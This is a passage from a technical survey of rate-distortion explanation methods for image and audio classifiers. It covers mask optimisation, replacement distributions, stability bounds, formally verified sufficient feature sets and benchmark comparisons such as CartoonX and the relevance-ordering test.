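which, for a given sum, is lowest when the two entries are equal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best relaxed mask is about $(0.38, 0.38)$. Rounding it to zeros and ones would discard both pixels and raise the distortion to 1/12, although keeping one pixel suffices.

Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, acknowledge that the relaxed problem allows mask values between zero and one, but they did not see such values in practice. They also use a method that Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) had applied to photographs in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. The method gives each feature $i$ a probability $\theta_i$ of being in the mask and adjusts these probabilities during the search. Every mask drawn from these probabilities contains only zeros and ones.

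For the two-pixel score, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\frac{(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)}{12} + \lambda(\theta_1 + \theta_2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, its lowest values are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are the correct explanations. More generally, the average is linear in each probability separately, so some mask of zeros and ones is always among the best solutions. But computing gradients through random zeros and ones is awkward, so both groups replace them with a smooth approximation whose values are usually close to 0 or 1. This makes the guarantee only approximate. Gradient descent can also stop at a solution that is only locally best.

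### Estimating the distortion

All these searches must estimate an average over random fillings. The simplest method, Monte Carlo, draws some fillings, runs the network on each and averages the squared changes in its output. If the score is a probability, 100 fillings give a standard error of at most 0.05. This may be too coarse for comparing two good masks, but gradient descent can draw new fillings at every step, so the errors partly average out.

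Macdonald and colleagues worried that sampling might be infeasible for large inputs and instead passed the mean and variance of the altered picture through the network. A linear layer transforms both exactly. At each ReLU neuron, the method assumes that the input $z$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

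where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A similar formula gives the variance. After the last layer, the mean and variance of the score determine the distortion.

The two-pixel score can be used to check the method, because it equals $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, a network with one ReLU neuron. With neither pixel kept, the method gives the correct distortion, 1/12. With one kept, it gives about 0.001, while the true value is zero. The error arises because the assumed Gaussian extends above zero, while the neuron's actual input is never positive.

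In a deep network such errors can build up, and neurons also depend on each other. The version of the method that needs less computation ignores the correlations between neurons. The other version approximates them with 30 factors, which Macdonald and colleagues estimate from the training images. The two versions produced similar maps for a handwritten 6, both marking the area at the top that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8. They differed more for a photograph of a dog, where the version with correlations highlighted finer details of the face.

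### Greedy search and fixed budgets

Greedy search avoids fractional masks. It starts with no features, tries adding each one, keeps the one that lowers the distortion most, and repeats. Choosing 80 of 784 pixels this way takes 59,560 distortion estimates, so Heiß and colleagues recommend it only when there are few candidate features and the explanation needs few of them.

Greedy search can fail badly when features matter only together. For example, suppose the features are binary, those not kept are replaced by fair coin flips, and the score is the sum of 0.9 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0.1 if $x_3 = 1$. At $(1,1,1)$, keeping $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not lower the distortion, so greedy search picks $x_3$ first. With a budget of two features, it ends at a distortion of 0.405, whereas keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have given 0.005.

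Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, return to relaxed masks but replace the penalty with a fixed budget, $\|s\|_1 \le k$. This spares the user from finding a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm handles the budget as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the distortion with respect to the mask.
2. It forms a mask with ones at the $k$ features for which this gradient is most negative (or fewer, if fewer are negative).
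3. It moves the current mask part of the way towards the new one, and repeats with generally smaller steps.

Every result stays within the budget because it is an average of masks that are within it. The budget limits the sum of the entries, not the number of features, so $(½, ½)$ meets a budget of one even though it uses two features.

In their experiments, increasing the budget mostly added features to those already chosen. But a mask optimised for one budget did worse at others, so they also ranked features by averaging the masks for several budgets. Another variant optimises the ranking directly by minimising the average distortion over every number of kept features from 1 to $n - 1$. This requires a matrix as large as a full Hessian, so they used it only on digits. The ordinary version takes a few seconds to produce an accurate map.

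### Noise or realistic pictures

The replacement distribution is part of the question that an RDE answers, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

The objection to replacing discarded features with noise is that networks are not trained on such pictures. Training a classifier to separate dogs from trucks does not determine how it should classify a patch of fur surrounded by static. Heiß and colleagues argue that if the output changes on such a picture, the discarded features need not have mattered, because the picture may lie in a region where the classifier never learned a meaningful boundary between classes.

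Chang and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with a generative network that produces plausible content to match the surroundings. They compared six kinds of filling on 1,971 ImageNet photographs, measuring how much of each map fell outside a box around the labelled object. The strongest generative network did best. Heuristic fillings such as noise and blur produced maps with more scattered marks, which may be artifacts of the unnatural pictures. But this measure favours maps that stay on the object, even when the classifier relies on the background. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should lie mostly outside the box.

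Newer generative models produce better images but have not settled the question. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses such a model to repaint only one region of an image so that the classifier's label changes. It also found that the classifier's gradients at noisy, partly generated images may steer the result away from natural images.

Realistic fillings can mislead, as the same boat example shows. Suppose the classifier responds only to water and the mask keeps only the boat. A good generative network will probably add water around the boat, so the classifier's score will stay high. The search would then select the boat as sufficient, even though the score depends on the water that the generative network put back.

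*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example of this problem. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal in the data. If we keep only $x_2$ and fill in $x_1$ with a realistic value given $x_2$, the filled-in value is always correct and the expected distortion is zero. So $x_2$ counts as a complete explanation even though the model ignores it. If we instead draw $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, the expected distortion is ½ when we keep only $x_2$ and zero when we keep only $x_1$, so minimising it selects the right feature.

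Their own criticism was of SHAP, which would give the two features equal credit in this example if it used realistic replacement values. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so measuring the effect of one input requires changing it while holding the others fixed. On this view, the replacement values must not depend on the kept features.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared independent and realistic replacements on predictions of loan default. Changing applicants' features in the order given by independent replacements lowered their predicted risk much more than using the order given by realistic ones. This strongly supports independent replacements for finding what would change the model's output, but it is less relevant to learning which features of real applicants go together with default. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta chose Gaussian noise for their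 experiments partly because replacements that adapt to the data can obscure a classifier's reasoning.

The argument for independence also holds when the missing features come from real data instead of noise. Janzing and colleagues draw them this way, without regard to the kept features. For a photograph, this would mean filling the gaps with pixels from another photograph. The mixture still looks odd, but each part consists of material the network has seen in training. This seems a better default than either static or a matching background for finding out what a network uses.

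The choice also changes the stable set. With independent Gaussian noise, the set is a full affine subspace. With realistic fillings, it contains only the plausible completions of the kept features. These make up a tiny part of that subspace but include the images the network is likely to receive. Two explanations with the same mask and the same expected distortion can therefore describe regions of very different sizes.

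An experiment by Heiß and colleagues shows that the way discarded inputs are filled in can change the explanation of the same prediction. Their network estimates radio signal strength across a city from a map of the buildings, the positions of the transmitters and some measurements. In one case the map lacked a building, but the network still predicted the radio shadow behind it. They used greedy search to find out which buildings and measurements were responsible. A second network filled in the discarded measurements from the kept buildings alone. Because it had fewer buildings to block the signal, its values were too high, so the search favoured inputs that would lower the predicted signal. It chose measurements in the shadow of the missing building. When they filled in only 2.5% of the discarded measurements and set the rest to zero, the search also chose measurements of strong signal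 just in front of the building.

### The instrument classifier

Heiß and colleagues also applied RDE with realistic fillings to a network that recognises instruments from single notes. They split each recording into frequencies between 20 and 8,000 hertz, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle). They trained a generative network to fill in missing magnitudes and phases so that a second network could not tell the result from a real recording. The training did not fully converge, but they considered the fillings good enough. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* includes the same experiment.

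The mask first had a separate entry for every magnitude and every phase. For one guitar note, the search kept the magnitudes between 30 and 60 hertz, where only guitars in the dataset have a characteristic slope. For a bass note, it kept those between 100 and 230 hertz. It also kept many frequencies with almost no sound, which suggests that the classifier responds to the absence of certain frequencies.

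They then reduced the mask to two entries, one for the whole magnitude spectrum and one for all the phases, and optimised it over all notes of an instrument at once. The table gives the resulting probabilities of keeping each part, rounded to two decimals:

| Instrument | Phase | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vocal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Organ | 1.00 | 0.83 |
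| Reed | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Flute | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Keyboard | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guitar | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mallet | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| String | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Heiß and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies largely on phase for most instruments. The search kept the phases for eight of the ten instruments, but for four of those eight it also mostly kept the magnitudes. The result for strings was the reverse of the result for guitar. For mallet instruments, the distortion was small compared with the penalty even when the generative network filled in everything, so there was little to gain from keeping either part.

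A value near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The penalty was 30 for each kept part, and the distortion is half the average squared change in the raw score. If the search found the best mask for guitars, filling in the magnitudes adds at most 30 to the distortion, which allows a typical change of up to $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7. If the other raw scores stayed the same, a drop of that size would divide the odds of "guitar" by more than 2,000. The actual change may have been much smaller, but the table does not show whether it was.

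The generative network could see the phases when it filled in the magnitudes. If it could guess the magnitudes well from them, the guitar's magnitudes would get a value near zero even if the classifier relied on them. Easy reconstruction may also explain why the search kept fewer phases where the phase changes smoothly with frequency. Heiß and colleagues suggest that the classifier needs fewer samples to recognise a smooth change, but the generative network can also easily reconstruct a smooth stretch from its neighbours. One could tell these explanations apart by replacing a guitar's magnitudes with those of a randomly chosen note from another instrument. If the score for "guitar" then fell sharply, the classifier would depend on magnitudes.

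## Whether low expected distortion gives stability over a larger region

All the searches for a mask aim at a low expected distortion. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* goes from there to a claim about a whole region of inputs in a few sentences. Broken into steps, the argument is:

1. The gradient and the Hessian at $x$ depend only on how the model behaves in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of $x$.
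2. The optimised mask makes the average change in the output small.
3. The replacement values reach far from $x$.
4. So the model is stable over the large set of inputs that this mask defines, while a mask chosen from the gradient and the Hessian tends to give stability only near $x$.

### What derivatives at one point leave open

If two networks give the same output for every input within a distance of 0.000001 of a photograph, they have the same gradient and Hessian at that photograph. A rule that uses only these derivatives must pick the same mask for both networks, even if they behave completely differently further out. So no such rule can guarantee stability over a wide region for every model.

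A rule without a guarantee can still pick a good mask, because the stable set depends on the mask and the replacement distribution, not on how the mask was found. If a gradient ranking and an RDE search choose the same 80 pixels of the handwritten digit, they define the same 704-dimensional set, and the model is equally stable on it. The claim that derivative-based masks tend to fail farther from the input is therefore a prediction about real networks, which step 1 alone does not establish.

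For a fixed number of kept features and a fixed replacement distribution, the best mask is by definition the one with the lowest expected distortion, so no other mask, including one chosen from derivatives, can have a lower one, whatever the model. This leaves open how much a low expected distortion implies about stability across the region, and whether the search finds the best mask.

### Small on average, large in places

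Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity with a small average can be large. For the squared change in the score, it gives

$$P\big(|f(x) - f(y)| \ge t\big) \le \frac{D(s)}{t^2}.$$

An expected distortion as low as 0.01 still allows the score to change by 0.3 or more in up to 11% of fillings, and by 0.5 or more in up to 4%. These bounds cannot be tightened without more information. For example, a score that drops by 0.3 for one filling in nine, and otherwise stays the same, has an expected distortion of exactly 0.01.

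The exceptions may also be the inputs that people care about most. Suppose the 80 kept pixels lie on the stroke of a 3, and extra ink on the left would turn it into an 8. If the replacement values are uniform between 0 and 1, the stable set contains this 8, and a good classifier gives it a score near zero for "3". But the probability that random values bring all 704 other pixels within 0.1 of the 8 is less than $10^{-490}$, so the expected distortion can be tiny even though the set contains a clear picture of another digit. Replacements that look like real handwriting would produce the 8 far more often.

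Gaussian noise makes the problem worse, because the stable set then includes images with pixel values of 1,000 or −1,000. Along any straight line, the raw score of a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, so it changes without limit unless its final slope is exactly zero. The raw score is therefore almost never stable on the whole set, however low the distortion.

If the score is continuous and the expected distortion is exactly zero, the score is constant on the whole stable set, as with the two-pixel score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ when one pixel is kept. Any exception would have a small neighbourhood of further exceptions, which would occur with positive probability and raise the average. In high dimensions, however, an expected distortion of almost zero does not rule out exceptions, because the neighbourhood of an exception can have a probability as tiny as that of the 8. Small average squared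 gradients limit the variance through the Poincaré inequality, but they do not rule out such exceptions either.

Kolek and colleagues wrote only that the model will "act similarly" on the set, which can be read as a claim about most fillings. That claim is reasonable, and one can test it by sampling. If none of 100 fresh random fillings changes the score by 0.3 or more, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all fillings do. The 11% from Markov's inequality is an upper bound, and the true share of large changes may be much smaller. Low distortion therefore supports stability for typical draws from the replacement distribution. A user who worries about a rare but meaningful input needs a stronger guarantee.

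### A wide set with no thickness

Even if the score is constant on the stable set, it can change abruptly right next to the set. Each kept feature has one exact value throughout the set, so the set extends a long way in some directions but has no thickness in others. It therefore contains no ball around the input, however small.

For example, with the score $\sin(1000\,x_1)$ at the point $(0, 0)$, keeping $x_1$ and randomising $x_2$ gives an expected distortion of zero, but raising $x_1$ by 0.0016 lifts the score from 0 to almost 1. A second photograph of the same scene would differ slightly in every pixel, so it would lie outside the stable set of the first.

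"Larger" thus means larger only in some directions, whereas a trust region extends in every direction but often not far. For the two-pixel score at $(1,1)$, keeping the first pixel gives a stable set that is one edge of the square of possible inputs. All the derivatives are zero at that point, so the local prediction is that the score stays at 1, which is correct in every direction up to a distance of 0.71. The score is 1 wherever $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, which is half of the square, and neither the edge nor the derivatives show that whole region.

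A defender of RDE can answer that the kept features are supposed to stay as they are, since the explanation is that their present values suffice. If the score cannot change too steeply, the set also gains some thickness. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and someone moves the kept features by a distance $\eta$. The new distortion $D'$, still measured from the original score, satisfies

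$$\sqrt{D'} \le \sqrt{D(s)} + L\eta.$$

With $D(s) = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, a move of 0.1 raises the distortion to at most 0.04. With $L = 100$, the same bound is guaranteed only for moves of up to 0.001. A low expected distortion does not determine $L$, so finding the thickness requires separate knowledge of the model's slopes.

### The noise sets the reach

The definition of expected distortion does not require the replacements to be far from $x$. The user chooses the replacement distribution, and a narrow one turns RDE into a gradient method.

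To see this, let the replacement for feature $i$ be $v_i = x_i + \sigma \xi_i$, where the $\xi_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Let $U$ be the set of features that the mask does not keep, and $g_i$ the entries of the gradient at $x$. If $\sigma$ is small, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$f(y) - f(x) \approx \sigma \sum_{i \in U} g_i\, \xi_i.$$

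Squaring this sum produces terms in $\xi_i^2$, which average 1, and terms in $\xi_i \xi_j$ for different features, which average 0. So

$$D(s) \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in U} g_i^2.$$

For narrow noise, the mask with the lowest distortion keeps the chosen number of features with the largest $g_i^2$, so the RDE selects the brightest pixels of the plain saliency map. *Feature-Preserving Rate-Distortion Optimization in Image Coding for Machines* (2024) uses the same approximation to compress images that a network will process. When the compression errors are small, it replaces the squared change in the network's features with $\|J(x)(\hat{x} - x)\|^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the compressed image and $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives.

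The Hessian enters at the next order. Suppose the score is exactly quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The change in the score is then the sum of a linear part and a quadratic part:

$$f(y) - f(x) = \sigma \sum_{i \in U} g_i\, \xi_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_{i,j \in U} H_{ij}\, \xi_i\, \xi_j.$$

When we square this, the product of the two parts contains three factors of $\xi$ and averages zero. The square of the quadratic part contains four. Their average is 3 if all four belong to the same feature, 1 if they form two pairs from different features, and 0 otherwise. Adding everything up gives

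$$D(s) = \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in U} g_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}\left[\Big(\sum_{i \in U} H_{ii}\Big)^2 + 2 \sum_{i,j \in U} H_{ij}^2\right].$$

This holds for noise of any size, so the gradient and Hessian of a quadratic model at a single point determine the expected distortion of every mask. For example, if the score is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the point is $(0,0)$, randomising $x_1$ gives an expected distortion of $\sigma^2$, and randomising $x_2$ gives $3\sigma^4$. If we can keep only one feature, the best choice is $x_1$ when $\sigma$ is below about 0.58 and $x_2$ when it is above. The gradient alone would always favour $x_1$, but the gradient and Hessian together identify the better feature at every noise level.

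The ripple function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$ is not quadratic, and there the outcome depends even more strongly on the noise. At $(1, 0)$, with Gaussian noise centred on the input and a budget of one feature, the distortions are:

| Noise size $\sigma$ | Distortion if $x_1$ stays | Distortion if $x_2$ stays | Feature RDE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000099 | 0.00000001 | $x_2$ |
| 0.001 | 0.000043 | 0.000001 | $x_2$ |
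| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | $x_1$ |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | $x_1$ |

With noise smaller than about 0.007, RDE makes the same mistake as the saliency map and keeps the feature whose effect over a wider region is very small. Optimising the mask does not prevent this, because the mask only determines which features may vary, while how far they vary depends on the noise.

The published experiments with RDE use wide noise, so step 3 holds for them. For photographs, Kolek and colleagues drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph's pixel values. Their photographs had 256 by 256 pixels and three colour channels, so if the standard deviation is 0.25, replacing every pixel value with noise moves the input a distance of about 157. The experiments with SmoothHess, by comparison, tested Taylor approximations up to a distance of 1, although on smaller pictures. RDE's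 wide noise makes it depend on the model's behaviour far from the photograph, unlike a gradient.

### Sensitivity and sufficiency in a linear model

If the local nature of derivatives were the only problem, gradient explanations and RDE should agree for a linear model, where the gradient is exact everywhere. They can still disagree. Let the score be $w^\top x + b$, and let the replacement for feature $i$ have mean $m_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2$, independently of the others. The expected distortion is

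$$D(s) = \sum_{i \in U} w_i^2\, \tau_i^2 + \Big(\sum_{i \in U} w_i\,(x_i - m_i)\Big)^2.$$

A saliency map ranks features by the size of $w_i$. The distortion also depends on how widely each replacement varies and how far the feature's present value lies from the average replacement. Take the score $1.5\,x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(0.5, 1)$, with replacements drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first feature has the larger weight, but its value equals the average replacement, so randomising it gives a distortion of 0.19. Randomising the second feature, which is at its maximum, gives 0.33, so RDE keeps the second feature if it can keep only one.

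Features can also cancel each other. For example, the score $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5\,x_3$ equals 0.5 at $(1,1,1)$. If the features that the mask drops are replaced with 0, keeping only $x_3$ leaves the score at 0.5, so $x_3$ alone is sufficient, although it has the smallest weight in magnitude. Keeping only $x_1$ raises the score to 1, and keeping only $x_2$ lowers it to −1. Someone who wants a small part of the input that reproduces the score should therefore look at $x_3$, even though changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ by the same amount would affect the score more.

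RDE gives lower distortion in both examples, as it must. But the gradient contains all the information needed to find the same masks, since it gives the weights that go into the formula. The saliency map does worse because it ranks features by sensitivity, whereas the 2021 remark attributes the difference to the local nature of derivatives. In a real network, both may contribute. A fair test of the remark would therefore choose masks from derivatives by a rule that aims at sufficiency, such as one using the quadratic formula for $D(s)$, instead of just taking the brightest pixels of a map.

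### When the search misses the best mask

The comparison holds by definition only for the best mask, which no practical search is guaranteed to find. Kolek and colleagues note that the relaxed problem need not be convex, and Macdonald and colleagues describe locally best masks as the computationally feasible goal for their fixed-budget version. A mask found by an actual search could therefore have higher distortion than one chosen from derivatives.

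The start of the search also matters, because RDE is itself a local method while the mask keeps nearly every feature. In the 2021 experiments with photographs, every mask entry began at 1. The distortion does not change to first order there, so only the penalty on kept features drives the first step, which lowers every entry by 0.003. For a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25, this step puts the typical altered picture about 0.5 from the original, and ten such steps would put it about 5 away. The search therefore leaves the immediate neighbourhood early in its 2,000 steps, each of which used 64 noise samples to estimate the distortion.

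One can easily repair this weakness by estimating the distortion of the final RDE mask and of a derivative-based mask of the same size, using the same fresh fillings for both, and keeping the mask with the lower estimate. Apart from sampling error, the RDE then has no higher expected distortion than the derivative-based mask, even if a better mask exists that neither method found.

### Sets that suffice in every case

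A separate line of research looks for features that fix the prediction, without averaging over the others. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set $S$ of features a sufficient reason if the predicted class stays the same for every setting of the features outside $S$. The probabilistic version requires the class to stay the same with probability at least $\delta$, as in the $\delta$-relevant sets of Wäldchen and colleagues.

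According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), a set of features that preserves the class with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest set that always preserves it, even for a linear model. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the others a weight of 1, and the model outputs "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. The input is all ones. If we keep only the first feature and set the other 999 by fair coin flips, the output changes only if fewer than 250 of them come up 1, which has a probability below $10^{-54}$. Guaranteeing that the output never changes requires keeping 250 more features.

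For a neural network, software called a verifier can check every case at once by passing ranges of values through the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network and the input $(0, 1, 1)$. The last two features are fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron has weights of 2, 2 and 1, so it receives between 3 and 5. Passing the ranges through the rest of the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for the first class and between 46 and 55 for the second. The second class always scores higher, so fixing the last two features is enough to guarantee the prediction.

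To find a small set, the standard algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the verifier cannot confirm that the rest still suffice. This takes one check per feature, and each check is slow for a large network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the largest error this could cause. A set that suffices for the smaller network then also suffices for the original. If a check fails, they test the counterexample on the original network. If it is not a real counterexample, they split some merged neurons and repeat the check.

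They also tested how often sets from two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), suffice in every case. The table gives the results for 100 images of each kind. The set sizes are averages under time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Average size of verified set | Average time to find it | Anchors sets that suffice | SIS sets that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
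| Handwritten digits | 204 | 2 minutes | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 308 | 20 minutes | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 231 | 2.8 hours | 17% | 6% |

Sets that look sufficient in a sample thus usually have exceptions. A set fails this test if it has even one exception, so the result does not show that exceptions are common within a set. RDE was not tested, but it also relies on samples, and there is no reason to expect its masks to pass.

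The verified sets also have a weakness with respect to the 2021 claim, because their guarantee holds only while the features outside the set stay within a limited distance of their original values. It covers every case in that neighbourhood, whereas RDE with wide noise covers most cases in a much larger region. Even with this restriction, an average explanation of a digit includes about a quarter of its 784 pixels.

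Removing features one by one works when a sufficient set must preserve the output in every case, because adding a feature to such a set can never make it insufficient. The probabilistic version lacks this property, as in the earlier example "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$", where keeping $x_3$ as well as $x_1$ makes the output less stable. A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller sufficient one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set without smaller sufficient subsets for a neural network, even if the replacements come from a fixed, finite dataset. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that the problem is hard even for single decision trees. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, looks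 for sets that preserve the class with at least a chosen probability, but its proof that these sets are minimal assumes that adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

The difficulty disappears if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining a single one. One then measures the probability that two random inputs with the same values for the kept features receive the same class. Keeping more features never lowers this probability, so removing features one by one works again. However, the result is a set of features that matter across the whole dataset, which does not explain why a particular photograph received its label.

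Simpler models also help. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that, for a general network, finding the smallest set that suffices in every case is even harder than an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions. But *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that apply a separate small network to each feature and add up the results, so one can calculate how far each feature could lower the score by itself. Releasing the features with the smallest possible drops first, and stopping before their total could change the prediction, leaves the smallest sufficient set. This works only because the features do not interact.

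### Adding features back

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define stability by restoring parts of the original input. They cut a photograph into 196 patches, keep the 49 that an explanation ranks highest, and set all the others to zero. Then they add some of the missing patches back and check whether the network's label changes. If the explanation is good, they argue, more of the same photograph should not overturn the label. They define two properties:

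- **Hard stability:** an explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if no way of adding up to $r$ patches changes the label.
- **Soft stability:** the stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all ways of adding up to $r$ patches that leave the label unchanged.

A stability rate of 1 is the same as hard stability. In one example, the patches that LIME selects from a photograph of a loggerhead turtle are enough to produce the correct label, but adding three more changes the label to "coral reef".

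Checking every combination is usually impossible, but estimating the share is easy. One draws $N$ of the possible additions at random and counts how many preserve the label. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, this is 150 samples, regardless of the size of the network or the number of patches. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives an example with a photograph of a cardoon. With up to four patches added, 96.7% of the 150 samples kept the label, so the true rate is probably at least 86.7%.

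If every sample keeps the label, even fewer are needed. With 22 samples, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the additions change the label. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but it still allows exceptions. An actual guarantee for every addition requires a different technique, which averages the network's output over many copies of the picture with patches missing at random. If each patch stays with probability $\lambda$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities of the averaged network, the label is safe for up to

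$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

added patches. Since $p_1 - p_2$ is at most 1, the radius is at most 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and at most 2 for $\lambda = 0.25$. The averaging also costs accuracy. In the earlier draft, the accuracy of a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, fell from 89.3% to 80.9% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 66.3% at $\lambda = 0.25$. For RoBERTa, a language model that classified the emotion in tweets, it fell from 83.4% to 72.7% and 39.8%. A guarantee for every case thus covers two patches out of 147 and applies to a much worse classifier, while the stability rate gives useful information about the original one for dozens of added patches.

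The stability rate barely depends on $r$ once $r$ reaches about 90, because the samples are uniform over all combinations of up to $r$ missing patches. Most subsets of the 147 missing patches contain about 73 of them, so a typical sample at these radii restores about half. The samples hardly ever include a nearly complete photograph.

The main experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10,700 tweets. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than Integrated Gradients and MFABA, another gradient-based method, and all four did better than a random choice of patches. For RoBERTa the differences were smaller. Explanations that look similar can also have very different stability rates. For one photograph, the research group's blog, DebugML, gives 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP when up to two patches are added.

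Restoring features is a different test from randomising them. Every picture in Jin and colleagues' test consists of pieces of one photograph on a blank background, so the test does not measure how the network responds to other content. For the score $x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, 0)$, with only $x_1$ kept, restoring $x_2$ changes nothing because its original value is the same as the blank, but replacing it with a uniform random number gives an expected distortion of 1/3. RDE also compares each altered picture with the original, whereas the stability rate compares it with the masked picture. An explanation whose patches produce the wrong label can therefore have a perfect stability rate, as long as restoring other patches does not change that label.

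The lower rates of the gradient methods are weak evidence for the 2021 claim. The experiments included neither RDE nor masks chosen from a plain gradient or a Hessian, and the two gradient methods tested both combine gradients from several inputs. LIME and SHAP also have an advantage in this test, because they rank patches by running the network on pictures with patches missing. Han and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in their experiment on life expectancy.

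## Tests of the two kinds of explanation on image classifiers

Jin and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives the original label when parts of a photograph are restored, but they did not test RDE. The researchers who introduced RDE designed a similar test in 2019 and used it to compare their masks directly with gradient maps.

### The relevance-ordering test

Macdonald and colleagues adapted an older procedure called pixel flipping. Their version takes one picture and one explanation of it:

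1. Rank the features from most to least relevant, breaking ties at random.
2. Draw a completely random picture.
3. Give the top-ranked features their original values, and record the squared difference between the network's score and the original score.
4. Restore more and more features in order of rank, recording the difference each time.
5. Repeat with other random pictures, and average the results.

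After $k$ features are restored, the average estimates the expected distortion of the mask that keeps the top $k$. Plotted against $k$, these averages form a curve that falls quickly if the ranking is good. For the earlier score $1.5\,x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.5, 1)$, the curve starts at 0.52, when both features are random. Restoring $x_1$ first, which is the feature a saliency map ranks highest, lowers it to 0.33, while restoring $x_2$ first lowers it to 0.19.

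Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and three methods that pass a signal backwards through the network by special rules: Guided Backprop, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition. They used one network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99% accuracy and another that classified colour photographs from the ten-class STL-10 collection with 93.5% accuracy. They tested the methods on 50 images from each collection, with 512 random pictures for each digit image and 64 for each photograph.

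On the digits, distortion fell fastest for RDE. On the photographs, RDE had the lowest distortion when few features had their original values, but not at every point. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because RDE marks a few features as relevant and is not designed to rank the rest.

### Combining several budgets

Macdonald and colleagues addressed this weakness in a follow-up that used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. They kept the same networks and numbers of images, and also recorded how often the networks labelled the partly restored pictures correctly. A mask for one budget does worse at others, so they averaged the masks for several budgets. The resulting ranking came close to the best single mask at each point. On the digits, the variant that optimises the ranking directly did best overall.

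Each photograph consisted of 150,528 values, and the averaged ranking combined 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000. This ranking did better than the 2019 version of RDE at every point on the curve. The 2019 masks were about as sparse as those for a budget of 2,000, or 1.3% of the values, which helps to explain why they did worse later in the test. The new ranking's curves did not fall steadily between 30% and 70% of restored values, probably because the largest budget covered only a third of the values.

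All versions of RDE clearly beat the other methods on both datasets, especially when few features were restored. They also produced a higher share of correct labels.

### Masks on wavelets

A mask that does well in this test can still be hard to read. The penalty for keeping a pixel is the same whether or not its neighbours are kept, so the mask is often a scatter of dots.

CartoonX, the wavelet version of RDE by Kolek and colleagues, penalises the mask for keeping wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large smooth area, while a sharp edge takes many fine ones. Details therefore add more to the penalty than smooth areas do, and the search keeps a detail only if the classifier's output depends on it enough. The explanation is a simplified picture instead of a heat map. In one photograph of a sports car, CartoonX blurs the dogs and the other car in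 the scene, and the network still classifies the picture as a sports car.

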